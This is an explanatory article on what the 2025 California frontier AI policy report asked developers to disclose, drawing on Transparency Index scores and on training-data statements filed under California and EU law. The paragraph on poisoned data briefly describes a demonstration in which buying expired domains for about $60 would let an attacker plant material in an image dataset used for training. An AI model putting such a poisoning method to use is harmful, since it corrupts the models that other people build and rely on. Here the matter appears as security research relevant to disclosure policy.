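# What California's 2025 Frontier AI Policy Report Said Developers Should Disclose

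## What did the California report ask AI developers to disclose?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, sets out policy principles for governing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report, and the final version came out on 17 June 2025. In its chapter on transparency, Bommasani and colleagues identify five subjects on which they think AI companies tell the public too little: how they obtain training data, how they manage risk, how they secure their models against theft, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. The report is only advisory, but the California Governor's Office (2025) described SB 53, a transparency act that Newsom signed that September, as building on its recommendations.

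### A veto and a commission

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm.

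Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main complaint in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill sorted models by cost and size. It would have put strict rules on even the most basic uses of a large model while ignoring a small, specialised one that might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wrote that a California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science."

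On the same day, Governor Newsom asked three people to help with a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, their capabilities and their risks, according to the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047, the broadcaster KQED noted at the time.

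The three led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Twenty other scholars joined them, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment as lead writers. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and accepted public comments until 8 April. It received more than 60 comments and finished the report in June.

The report covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to build and can support many different applications. One foundation model may power a chatbot, a coding tool and a company's customer service line, sometimes without the users knowing. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. In March 2025 the working group's examples included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3. The developer is the company that builds the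 model, not the businesses that distribute it or build products on it. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy, so some developers guard them closely. Others let anyone download them, and their models are called "open-weight".

### Why disclosure

The working group argued for disclosure because the evidence on some AI risks was incomplete. It drew its account of the risks from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In 2025, there was already clear evidence of some harms from AI, such as scams, biased outputs and privacy violations. The evidence was growing but unclear for AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, large-scale job losses, and loss of human control over AI systems. Experts interpreted the unclear evidence so differently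 that some thought serious harm was decades away and others thought it could come within months. Legislators who act early may therefore pass rules that turn out to be useless, but if they wait, they may act too late, a problem Bengio's group called the "evidence dilemma".

Time alone will not close the evidence gap, because developers know the most about what their models can do and what risks they pose. Bommasani and colleagues cited the tobacco and energy industries as a warning of what can happen when companies keep such knowledge to themselves. They concluded that policy should produce evidence as well as rely on it, and recommended "evidence-generating" measures: public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

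Companies could disclose all this voluntarily, and some do. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit that commented on the draft, gave two reasons not to rely on voluntary disclosure. Companies measure the same risk in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Companies that publish freely today may also stop when competition increases, and the Center believed some had already begun to do so.

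Government can also use the information. Agencies that buy AI services need to know what they are buying. Legislators can better judge whether another rule is necessary if they know which precautions developers already take. Knowing how each developer behaves also helps enforcement officials decide where to use their limited staff and money.

The working group treated transparency as a means to other goals, "instrumental, rather than terminal", and often an insufficient one. A developer's account of its own safety work may be wrong or flattering, so someone independent has to be able to check it. Even an honest developer can disclose only what it knows, and the working group doubted that developers alone could fully understand the risks of their own technology. For both reasons, it adopted the arms control phrase "trust but verify" and paired disclosure with legal protection for outside researchers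 who test models and for employees who report wrongdoing.

### The five areas

The working group chose areas where the industry as a whole was opaque and where there were clear arguments that more openness would help. Its main evidence of opacity was the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers from 0 to 100 on what they disclose.

| Area | What developers would disclose | Interest it serves |
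|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Whether training data came from crawling the internet, from licences or from paid human work | Competition, safety, security and copyright |
| Safety practices | The risks of a model, the measures against them, and the reasoning that connects the two | Understanding how developers manage risk; helping companies that build on the model to adapt their own precautions |
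| Security practices | How well the developer can keep insiders and outsiders from stealing unreleased model weights | Protection of valuable assets on which many applications depend |
| Pre-deployment testing | What the developer and outside testers examined before release, how thoroughly, and how independent the outsiders were | Early warning of a model's effects; keeping the public from reading too much into a test |
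| Downstream impact | Where in the economy people use the models, and for what | Measuring effects on work and society; locating harm; grounding policy |

The last row is only partly a demand on developers. A developer that has released its weights often cannot tell who is running the model, so the working group suggested looking to the companies that host models. These companies can count downloads, queries and users, and could publish periodic reports.

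The report says only that "additional transparency would be desirable" in these areas. The working group stated that it was not arguing for or against any particular bill, and it did not draft a reporting form or set a schedule for developers. But one of the report's opening principles is firmer, saying that good transparency "begins with requirements on industry to publish information". So the working group favoured legal requirements in general and left their content to the legislature.

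The draft report drew both praise and calls for more specific guidance. A tech industry association praised it, and Wiener told CalMatters, a California news site, that he was considering which of its recommendations to put into SB 53, then still a bill. Jonathan Mehta Stein, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that the draft mostly urged the state to wait and see and gave lawmakers little direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a supporter of SB 1047, called it progress but wanted it to recommend specific actions for specific companies.

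The Center for Democracy & Technology made the same complaint, with specific requests. It wanted developers to explain how they decide that a model is safe enough to release, and to describe their tests in enough detail for independent experts to repeat them. It also pointed out that the draft did not address timing. Companies usually publish safety information alongside a major release, but they now update their models often, and several small updates can add up to a considerably different model. The Center suggested reports at regular intervals as well as with major releases. The final text added a passage on free-speech limits to compulsory disclosure, which the Center had also requested, but did not include a timetable.

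This vagueness is reasonably defensible. Newsom had asked for analysis, and a legislature can fit principles to a bill more easily than it can adopt someone else's disclosure form. But the report does not specify how much disclosure is enough. If one developer published a paragraph on its safety practices and another published a hundred pages, the chapter would provide no basis for deciding whether the paragraph was sufficient.

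### What is missing from the list

The Index covers much more than the five areas. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers how much computing power and energy they had used to train a model, what hardware they had used, and how much carbon the training had emitted. They also asked about the people who create and label training data: who employs them, where they live, what they earn and what labour protections they have. The original edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), gave seven of its 100 points to the computing questions, out of concern about environmental damage, and seven to the labour questions, out of concern about exploitative work.

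Neither subject is among the working group's five, even though Bommasani was a lead author of both the Index and the report. The working group lists paid human labour only as one way to acquire data, and does not mention wages or conditions.

The working group's remit partly explains these omissions. The group had set aside the environmental impact of data centres, which explains why energy and emissions are missing. It had also set aside AI's effects on labour and the future of work, but that is a separate issue from what developers pay the people who label their data. Data labour also meets at least one of the group's own criteria, since the 2024 Index named it among the subjects on which most developers had stayed opaque from one edition to the next.

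The list also omits computing power, which is even odder because the report seems to give a reason to include it. In its chapter on which companies a law should cover, the working group suggested that the amount of computation used in training might serve as an easy first filter, and noted that outsiders may be unable to verify the figure unless they can monitor the hardware.

None of the 100 indicators covers how a developer protects its model weights, so the working group had no score to cite for that area. It drew instead on a catalogue of security measures from the research organisation RAND.

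### Who should receive the information

A developer can disclose information to the public, a government agency, an auditor or its business customers. The working group said policy should "often prioritize" public disclosure. It argued that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and that government has too few resources to find everything itself.

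The report gave no source for the claim about who notices harm first, though the claim is plausible. The argument seems stronger for some disclosures than for others. A novelist can use a list of the books in a training set, but it is less clear how the public would use details of a company's defences against theft by its own staff, and those details could help a thief.

The working group wrote that disclosure to a small set of recipients, such as a government agency or a certified auditor, may sometimes be appropriate, depending on the policy's purpose. The European Union's AI Act already requires a public summary of training data but directs other information to regulators and to companies that build on the model. The safety commitments that AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 similarly combine public reporting with further detail for trusted parties, including the developer's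 home government. The working group did not specify which recipients suit each of its five areas of disclosure.

Some commenters on the draft wanted the report to favor confidentiality more, with more non-public disclosure and with redaction, which would let developers black out parts of what they publish. It is unclear whether these commenters were AI companies, because the working group had promised not to say who made which comments, and industry, academia and nonprofit groups each submitted at least a quarter of the comments. The working group's list of changes to the transparency chapter includes none that would increase confidentiality.

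Later proposals have been more willing to give different information to different audiences. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers models that companies use internally, for example to write code or to help train the next model. It proposes that developers tell the public in general terms what kinds of task these models perform, and tell regulators and trusted outside evaluators which parts of the training process the models work on and how much they do without supervision. Some facts would become public after a short delay. For example, a developer could tell auditors immediately which family of models an internal system belongs to, and tell everyone else later. This is more practical than a general preference for publicity, but the public has to rely on the regulators and evaluators to speak up when the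 public summary is misleading.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the same trade-off for safety reviews that a developer hosts and outside evaluators carry out. If the evaluators publish nothing, developers may be more willing to let them in, but outsiders cannot judge the review's scope, quality or conclusions. One compromise is to publish the findings but limit what the company may remove. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such limits in 2026. A developer could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" can be read broadly, and embarrassing findings usually matter commercially, so much would depend on who decides what qualifies.

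## How did the report show that the industry was opaque?

Bommasani and colleagues called the most influential developers "extremely opaque on critical topics". They quoted average scores of between 15% and 47% from the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index for three of their five areas, but none for security or for testing before release. The scores support their description well for training data and for the use of models after release, but less well for safety practices. The Index measures only whether a company has answered a question in public, regardless of the quality of the answer.

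### How the Index works

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the first edition in October 2023. They wrote 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, 32 indicators concerned the "upstream" resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 33 concerned the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and measures to reduce those risks. The other 35 concerned what happens "downstream", from the terms of use to the model's effects on the economy. The researchers divided these three domains into 23 subdomains, and most of the percentages in the California report are averages for a single subdomain.

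One indicator is whether the developer discloses its data sources. The scoring rule is included in *Responsible AI resources*, a collection on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. To earn the point, a developer must give a meaningful breakdown of its sources, for instance by naming websites, databases or data suppliers. A developer that says only that its data came from the internet or from "licensed sources" does not earn the point.

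For the first edition, the researchers searched the web for the answers themselves, but in 2024 they asked the companies. Bommasani and colleagues approached 19 developers, and 14 agreed to take part. Each developer chose one flagship model, such as GPT-4 for OpenAI or Claude 3 for Anthropic, and reported on it in writing against the 100 indicators. Two researchers then independently scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 85.3% of the 1,400 pairs of scores and settled the other 206 by discussion. The companies then saw their provisional scores and had several weeks to contest them or gain points by disclosing more information.

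An agreement rate of 85.3% is decent for judgements of this kind, although two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The scorers still disagreed at first on nearly 15 indicators per company. A company with 60 points is probably more open than one with 40, but a gap of three or four points means little.

### The scores that the working group quoted

The working group gave figures from the 2024 edition: 34% for training data, 32% for "data sourcing", 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations (measures that reduce those risks) and 15% for downstream impact.

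Ten indicators concern training data, so the 14 developers could score 140 points between them. Their average of 34% means that they scored about 48. BigCode, a research collaboration supported by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, scored all ten of its possible points, and without it the average drops to about 29%. No other developer scored on who had created the data, whether it was under copyright, what licences covered it, or whether it contained personal information.

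Disclosure about risks, at 47%, was similarly uneven. Twelve of the 14 developers described their model's risks, and eight demonstrated them with examples. But only five had tested for unintentional harms such as bias, and only four for deliberate misuse. No developer scored on four of the seven indicators for downstream impact: which market sectors the model affects, which individuals it affects, how people use it, and where in the world they use it.

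Downstream impact scored lowest among the 13 largest subdomains in the Index, but outside access to training data scored lower in the same edition, at 7%. The working group dropped the Index paper's qualification about the largest subdomains, so its description of impact as the area of "systemically worst transparency" is not quite right.

The 32% for data sourcing is harder to trace. The 2024 Index paper has no category of that name and gives no score of 32%, and the working group did not explain where the number came from. It cannot be the result for a single indicator, because four passes among 14 developers make 29% and five make 36%. Two indicators together could produce it, since nine points out of 28 is 32%, so perhaps the working group averaged a few of the ten data indicators. The public data repository of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* holds every developer's score on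 every indicator, so a reader could look for a combination that gives 32%. The difference between 32% and 34% does not affect the argument, but readers of a report to a governor should be able to find the source of its numbers.

Security had no score because it had no indicator. It is stranger that pre-deployment testing had no score, since the 2024 edition had several indicators on testing for harm and on evaluation by third parties. The working group could have quoted the two figures mentioned above, five and four developers out of 14, which are better evidence of the need for more openness about testing than the 47% is.

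### What the working group left out

The transparency chapter does not mention that developers scored 58 out of 100 on average, or that the average had been 37 seven months earlier. It also leaves out the subdomains where developers did well, such as capabilities (89%) and user interface (93%).

It was reasonable for the working group to quote low scores, because it was looking for areas of opacity. Companies have commercial reasons to publish what their models can do and how to use them, so high scores there are weak evidence that they would disclose anything awkward. The low scores were also persistent. The summary page for the 2024 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists the subjects that had seen no real progress since 2023: the copyright status and licensing of training data, the personal information in it, the effectiveness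 of safeguards, and downstream impact. All of these fall within the working group's five areas.

Still, a legislator deciding whether a law is necessary would want to know that the average rose 21 points without one. The working group should have reported the rise and then explained why it is less impressive than it looks.

The rise from 37 to 58 is less impressive than it looks because much of it came from the change of method. On average, 14.2 of the 58 points were for information that companies first released through the Index's own process. Without those points, the average would have been about 44. The 2023 scores may also have been too low, because people searching the web by hand miss things. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to look for disclosures by six companies that their own team had already researched. For the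 average company, the agent found relevant material that the team had overlooked on 13 indicators, and missed material that the team had found on eight. Not all of the overlooked material would have earned points, but it makes the hand-collected average of 37 look unreliable.

The data was also out of date. The companies had submitted their answers in February 2024, 16 months before the final report, and the models they covered, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, were no longer frontier models when it came out. The working group gave the year of the data but wrote about the scores in the present tense.

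The sample did not match the subject of the report either. The working group listed eight companies as examples of frontier developers, and the 2024 Index covered only four of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Tencent was missing, xAI had not taken part, and the researchers had not approached Alibaba or DeepSeek because they lacked contacts there. The sample did include several small firms, such as Adept, Writer and Aleph Alpha, that were not among the most influential developers.

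This mismatch probably made the industry look more open than its leading companies were. The three top scorers in 2024 were BigCode, Aleph Alpha and AI21 Labs. Based on the year-on-year changes that Wan and colleagues report, Anthropic scored 51 that year, OpenAI 49 and Google 47, all well below the average of 58. Meta was slightly above average, with 60. Wan and colleagues scored DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time in 2025, giving them 32, 26 and 14. A sample of only frontier developers would have supported the working group's argument better.

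Finally, some of the people who wrote the report had also helped to make the Index. Besides Bommasani, they include two senior advisers to the working group: Percy Liang, another author of the Index, and Daniel Ho, who sits on the Index's advisory board. The transparency chapter calls the Index "a key resource" without mentioning the overlap, though anyone who follows the citation will notice it. The overlap does not make the scores wrong, and the data are public. But people who know the Index this well should explain its limits, and the chapter does not discuss them. By contrast, the Index team published a statement of interests, which discloses that one author had worked in 2023 on projects affiliated with BigCode, the top scorer.

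### What a point is worth

Bommasani and colleagues deliberately scored developers leniently in the Index. They wrote that they usually rounded up when an answer deserved half a point, and that they gave a point to developers who said explicitly that they do not share the information in question.

In 2024, for example, OpenAI's score was one point higher than the year before, and its only new disclosure concerned the detection of AI-generated text. The company explained that it had withdrawn its detection tool because the tool was inaccurate, and that its current commitments covered only audio and visual content, which implied that it could not detect text from GPT-4. This disclosure is useful, but someone who saw only the score would be unlikely to guess that the extra point came from disclosing a missing safeguard.

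Several developers of open-weight models got no points for mitigations because they had not stated that they applied none. Other companies got no points for information that fell short of the standard, such as an assurance that the people who label their data earn more than the local minimum wage.

The researchers also do not compare a company's statements with its internal records when scoring, so a false answer can earn the same point as a true one if it is specific enough. They could not confirm that the flagship model a company chose was its most important one, and they acknowledged that a company might pick the model it had documented best.

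All indicators also count equally, so a developer gets one point for publishing its terms of use, the same as for showing that it tested the model for dangerous misuse. The total counts how many subjects a company has addressed, so a reader who cares about safety has to look at the individual answers. The total also leaves out private disclosure, though some developers told the researchers that they share much more with their customers than with the public.

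These weaknesses make high scores less reliable, but affect low scores less. If the researchers accept a vague answer, or even an explicit refusal, a company that still gets no point has probably said very little. The working group relied on low scores, so the Index's leniency mostly helps its case. The rule that every answer must be explicit weakens its case, but it should not matter much for subjects like copyright, where a company with nothing to hide has good reason to say so.

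### The 2025 edition

Wan and colleagues published the third edition in December 2025, six months after the California report. The average score fell to 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18.

The fall doesn't by itself show that the industry became much more secretive in 18 months, because the criteria also changed, as Stanford University (2025) warned when it announced the results. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 36 were adaptations of old ones, and 55 were new.

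Many of the new standards are stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Now it has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for in the later stages of development. The average score for capabilities fell from 89% to 40%, although 12 of the 13 companies still published test results for their models' abilities. Easy questions had therefore contributed a good deal to the 89% score, which the working group failed to mention. A few standards became more lenient. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and they can earn a point by explaining that a supplier has the information and they do not.

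The set of companies scored also changed. The researchers contacted 23 developers and scored 13, including four newcomers that average 21.5 points. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14. According to the project page of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, that is 30% of the companies contacted, compared with 74% the year before. The research team compiled the answers for the other six, including Anthropic, from public sources. Those six average 25 points, compared with 54 for the companies that wrote their own reports.

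Part of that gap exists because some companies really do disclose less. Wan and colleagues looked separately at six indicators that outsiders can check without help, such as whether the model's weights are public. Companies that had written their own reports met 4.6 of these on average, and the others met 3.5, a much smaller difference than 54 against 25. Scores in the Index also depend heavily on effort. During the final round of exchanges, companies gained almost ten points on average by clarifying or adding to their answers, and almost every answer from IBM followed the format of the researchers' examples.

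A fairer comparison uses only the nine companies that appear in both years. Their average fell from 55.3 to 49.2, a drop of six points instead of 17. Two of the nine improved, IBM by 31 points and Writer by 16, while the average of the other seven fell from 54 to 39.

Some companies clearly became less open, though nobody can say by how many points. The best evidence is that they stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company disclosed this in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Some of the fall in Mistral's score, however, reflects a change of product, because it entered an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

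The new edition also fills the two gaps in the working group's evidence. The table lists the scores the working group quoted next to the closest results from 2025. The rows do not show trends because the questions and companies are different.

| Area | 2024 scores in the California report | Closest results from the 2025 Index |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 34% for training data; 32% for "data sourcing" | 31% for data acquisition; 15% for data properties, such as size and languages |
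| Safety practices | 47% for risks; 31% for mitigations | 32% for risks; 37% for mitigations |
| Security practices | None | 8 of 13 companies describe how they prevent theft of model weights |
| Pre-deployment testing | None | 4 of 13 companies test for risks before release and publish the results at release |
| Downstream impact | 15% | 29% for impact; 25% for usage data |

The 2025 results mostly support the working group's choice of areas. Training data and usage are still among the lowest-scoring subjects, and few companies report risk tests when they release a model. Security is the exception, since most of the companies scored in 2025 disclosed enough to pass, some for the first time and in response to the Index.

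Scores on the 34 upstream indicators ranged from zero for Midjourney and Mistral to a full 34 for IBM. Wan and colleagues concluded that openness depends mainly on how much a company cares about it, since nothing in the market forces companies to disclose or prevents them from doing so. If they are right, the opacity that the working group described is largely a choice, and a legal requirement could change it. However, IBM does not compete at the frontier, so OpenAI or Google may find its choices harder to copy.

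There seems to be no 2026 edition, as the project page still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest at the end of July 2026. Some citations give the year as 2026 because the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the same paper that year (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026).

### Are open-weight developers more transparent?

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues distinguished openness from transparency. A developer can release its weights without disclosing where the training data came from. But they reported that open-weight developers "have so far demonstrated greater transparency", especially about how they build their models, and cited the 2024 Index for the correlation.

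The correlation was modest. In 2024 the six open developers' median score was 5.5 points higher than the eight closed developers'. The advantage came from the upstream domain, where open developers disclosed more about data and labour. The two groups' medians were equal on the downstream domain. Closed developers did better on risks, mitigations and usage policies, partly because several open developers did not describe their models' risks at all. The working group did not mention this, although safety practices are one of its five areas. With so few companies, one or two can determine the result in a subdomain, so neither group's lead is very secure.

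In 2025 the open developers split into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. (A later passage in the paper by Wan and colleagues gives 82.5 and 25.3, which do not match the final scores.) Open developers still had a higher mean score than other developers, 50 to 35, but a lower median, 32 to 37. Their mean was higher only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Wan and colleagues describe the other three as arguably the most salient open developers of 2025.

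They also write, mistakenly, that the lowest scorer in every edition kept its weights closed. The lowest scorer in 2024 was Adept, with 33 points, and its flagship model, Fuyu-8B, had open weights.

Some of the remaining correlation follows almost automatically from releasing the weights. One of the 2025 indicators is whether the weights are public. Four others cover basic facts about the model, such as its size, its architecture and the models from which it derives. All five open developers met at least three of these four, and Writer was the only closed developer to do so. Anyone who downloads a model can work out its size and much of its design, so the developer gives up little by stating them. Open weights reveal far less about the training data. AI21 Labs came third overall but scored nothing on the size, languages or subject matter of its training data.

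This matters for law because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act exempts open models from its transparency obligations unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They attribute the exemption to the benefits of open models, including greater transparency. The exemption must be partial, because they also say the Act requires a public summary of training data for all general-purpose models on the EU market.

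Keeping that summary compulsory makes sense because outsiders cannot read the data from the weights. An exemption is harder to defend for risks and safeguards. On the risk indicators in 2025, DeepSeek and Meta each scored 20% and Alibaba scored zero, and downloading their models would not tell anyone which dangers the companies had considered or tested for. The limit on systemic risk reduces the problem by removing the exemption for the most dangerous open models. But someone has to decide which models those are, and that is harder when a developer discloses little about its models' risks.

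## What should developers say about how they obtain training data?

Bommasani and colleagues wanted "more dedicated visibility into data acquisition", and the 2025 Index includes specific questions that developers could answer. California and the European Union now both require public statements about training data. The largest developers have published such statements, but the statements mostly describe kinds of data and seldom name a source. Developers have commercial reasons not to name sources, and also a legal one, because a candid answer can become evidence in a copyright suit.

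### Where the data comes from

Wan and colleagues devoted 12 of the Index's 100 questions to data acquisition. They asked for the five largest sources of each kind, ranked by volume, and usually for one or two other details, such as what the developer paid.

Much training data comes from web crawlers, which are programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Site owners can turn crawlers away with a file called robots.txt, but to refuse a particular crawler they have to know its name. The Index therefore asks for the crawler's name and the opt-out protocol it follows.

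Developers also license data from publishers, image libraries and data brokers. For this data, the Index covers compensation as well as sources. Readers worried about competition would also want to know whether the licence is exclusive.

Some data comes from people paid by the developer to write example answers or choose the better of two responses. The instructions these workers receive matter at least as much as the name of the firm that hired them, because a model trained on their choices will learn the preferences in those instructions. Users also provide data through their chats and coding sessions, often without noticing. A useful statement would name the products involved and explain how to opt out.

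Finally, developers use synthetic data, which another AI model has generated. They should name that model and say what the data was for. However, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from its output. A competitor that named an OpenAI model as a source might therefore be admitting a breach of contract.

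Shen and colleagues note that querying the finished model would not reveal whether people had consented to the use of their data, or what the data workers earned. To check a developer's answers on these points, a regulator would need to see the training data or the company's records, or wait for a complaint from someone who knew the answers were false.

### Four reasons to ask

The working group cited competition, safety, security and copyright as its four reasons for openness about data. It gave no examples, though there are some for each reason.

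An exclusive licence can keep data away from competitors. Shen and colleagues write that exclusive deals are beginning to appear, even for the questions used to test models. They cite a report that OpenAI had secretly funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A company with privileged access to a test can track its progress or even train on the questions, while its competitors cannot.

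The safety example is from 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of images. He found more than 3,000 entries he suspected were child sexual abuse material. Developers had already used the list to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was public, and a general description of a developer's image data would not have exposed the problem. But when developers name the datasets they use, other people can at least work out which models are affected when someone finds a problem.

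Poisoned data is material that an attacker plants so that a model will learn something harmful. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses, and some of these addresses were on domains that had expired. In a 2023 demonstration, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of a major dataset for about $60. If developers disclosed which datasets they used, customers could check whether a model had been trained on a vulnerable one, but attackers would also learn which datasets to target.

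The copyright question is whether the owners agreed to the use of their work. Authors learned from litigation that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books from collections such as Books3 and LibGen. Tyler Johnston points out in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the company's statement under California law does not mention them.

### California's twelve items

That law is AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its requirements, in California's *Civil Code section 3111*, cover generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022, whether free or paid. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. A developer must post its documentation before each release and each substantial modification. According to the full text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*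 (2024), substantial modifications include retraining that materially changes how the system performs.

The table lists the twelve required items alongside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. The summary covers all of OpenAI's systems in fewer than 300 words.

| Required item | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data; data from partners, users, human trainers and researchers; synthetic data |
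| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points (a range is enough) | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, image, audio and audiovisual |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Some "may be protected by copyright"; some is in the public domain |
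| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | OpenAI "partners" with third parties for access |
| Whether they include personal information | Some may |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Some may |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
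| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes |

Someone outside OpenAI who knew the industry could have written most of these answers. Anthropic's statement is longer and goes through the items one at a time. But *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Goodwin, found that neither company had identified a specific dataset.

Johnston argues that Anthropic did not meet even the letter of the law. It gave no dates of first use. It referred readers to its system cards for the period of collection, but he found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its newest public model. On consumer information, it wrote that the datasets may include some to the extent that the underlying material does, which is true of any dataset. It also described its data as "billions of tokens", which Johnston thought was too low by a factor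 of at least 10,000. Anthropic's later European filing, for Claude Opus 5, supports his view that the figure was too low, since it gives more than 10 trillion tokens for text alone. Johnston also emphasizes that an AI detector classified the whole statement as machine-written. That may suggest carelessness, but the missing dates are better evidence. He also thought that Anthropic's statement might be the best among its peers.

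It is hard to say whether statements like these violate the law, which requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define the phrase. According to Shen and colleagues, industry objections led lawmakers to replace "a description" with "a high-level summary" and to accept rough ranges for the number of data points. Lawmakers also named no agency to enforce the law and set no standard form. Shen and colleagues expect the state attorney general to enforce it under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. xAI has sued to have the law struck down.

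### The European template

The EU requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training content and, unlike California, provides a form for it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, one purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise their rights.

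On the form, a developer first chooses one of three size ranges for each type of data it used: text, image, audio and video. It then describes its public datasets, licensed data, other private data, crawled data, user data, synthetic data and any other data. The form also has fields for the names of the crawlers and the most relevant domain names crawled. At the end, the developer explains how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. The form has no field for whether a licence is exclusive or for what data workers earned.

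Three summaries from summer 2026 show how the largest developers fill it in: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
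| Date of summary | 2 September 2026, the day before release | 23 July 2026, the day of release | 2 July 2026, at least seven months after the first release |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl; unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | None |
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | A link to a list of Google's crawlers |
| Websites crawled | Categories only | Categories only | Categories only |
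| User data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions that users allow; employees' use of internal models | Google products, such as chats with Gemini Apps |
| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Unreleased Anthropic models and unnamed others | The Gemini 3 family and unnamed internal models |
| Other sources | Work by vendors and experienced professionals | "Acquired physical texts" | Data from Google's business operations and workforce |

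ChatGPT users learn from this that OpenAI may train on their conversations and that they can opt out, and website owners learn which crawler to block. Neither fact is new, though having both in one place is useful. But novelists learn almost nothing about whether a company copied their books.

Companies disclosed some facts on the European form that they left out of their California statements. Johnston had complained that Anthropic's California statement omitted the books the company bought and scanned. Its European summary mentions physical texts, but only in a single sentence without titles or quantities. OpenAI disclosed that it had used more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly as transcripts. Anthropic reported no audio, but it listed speech-to-text models among its sources of synthetic data, so it presumably transcribed some recordings.

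Other answers are puzzling. OpenAI says its crawled data dates from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so some of it must come from other people's crawls. When asked whether it had commercial licences from rights holders, OpenAI ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no", and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives. When asked to list large public datasets, Google named sectors, such as education and law, and it gave much the same answer about domain names.

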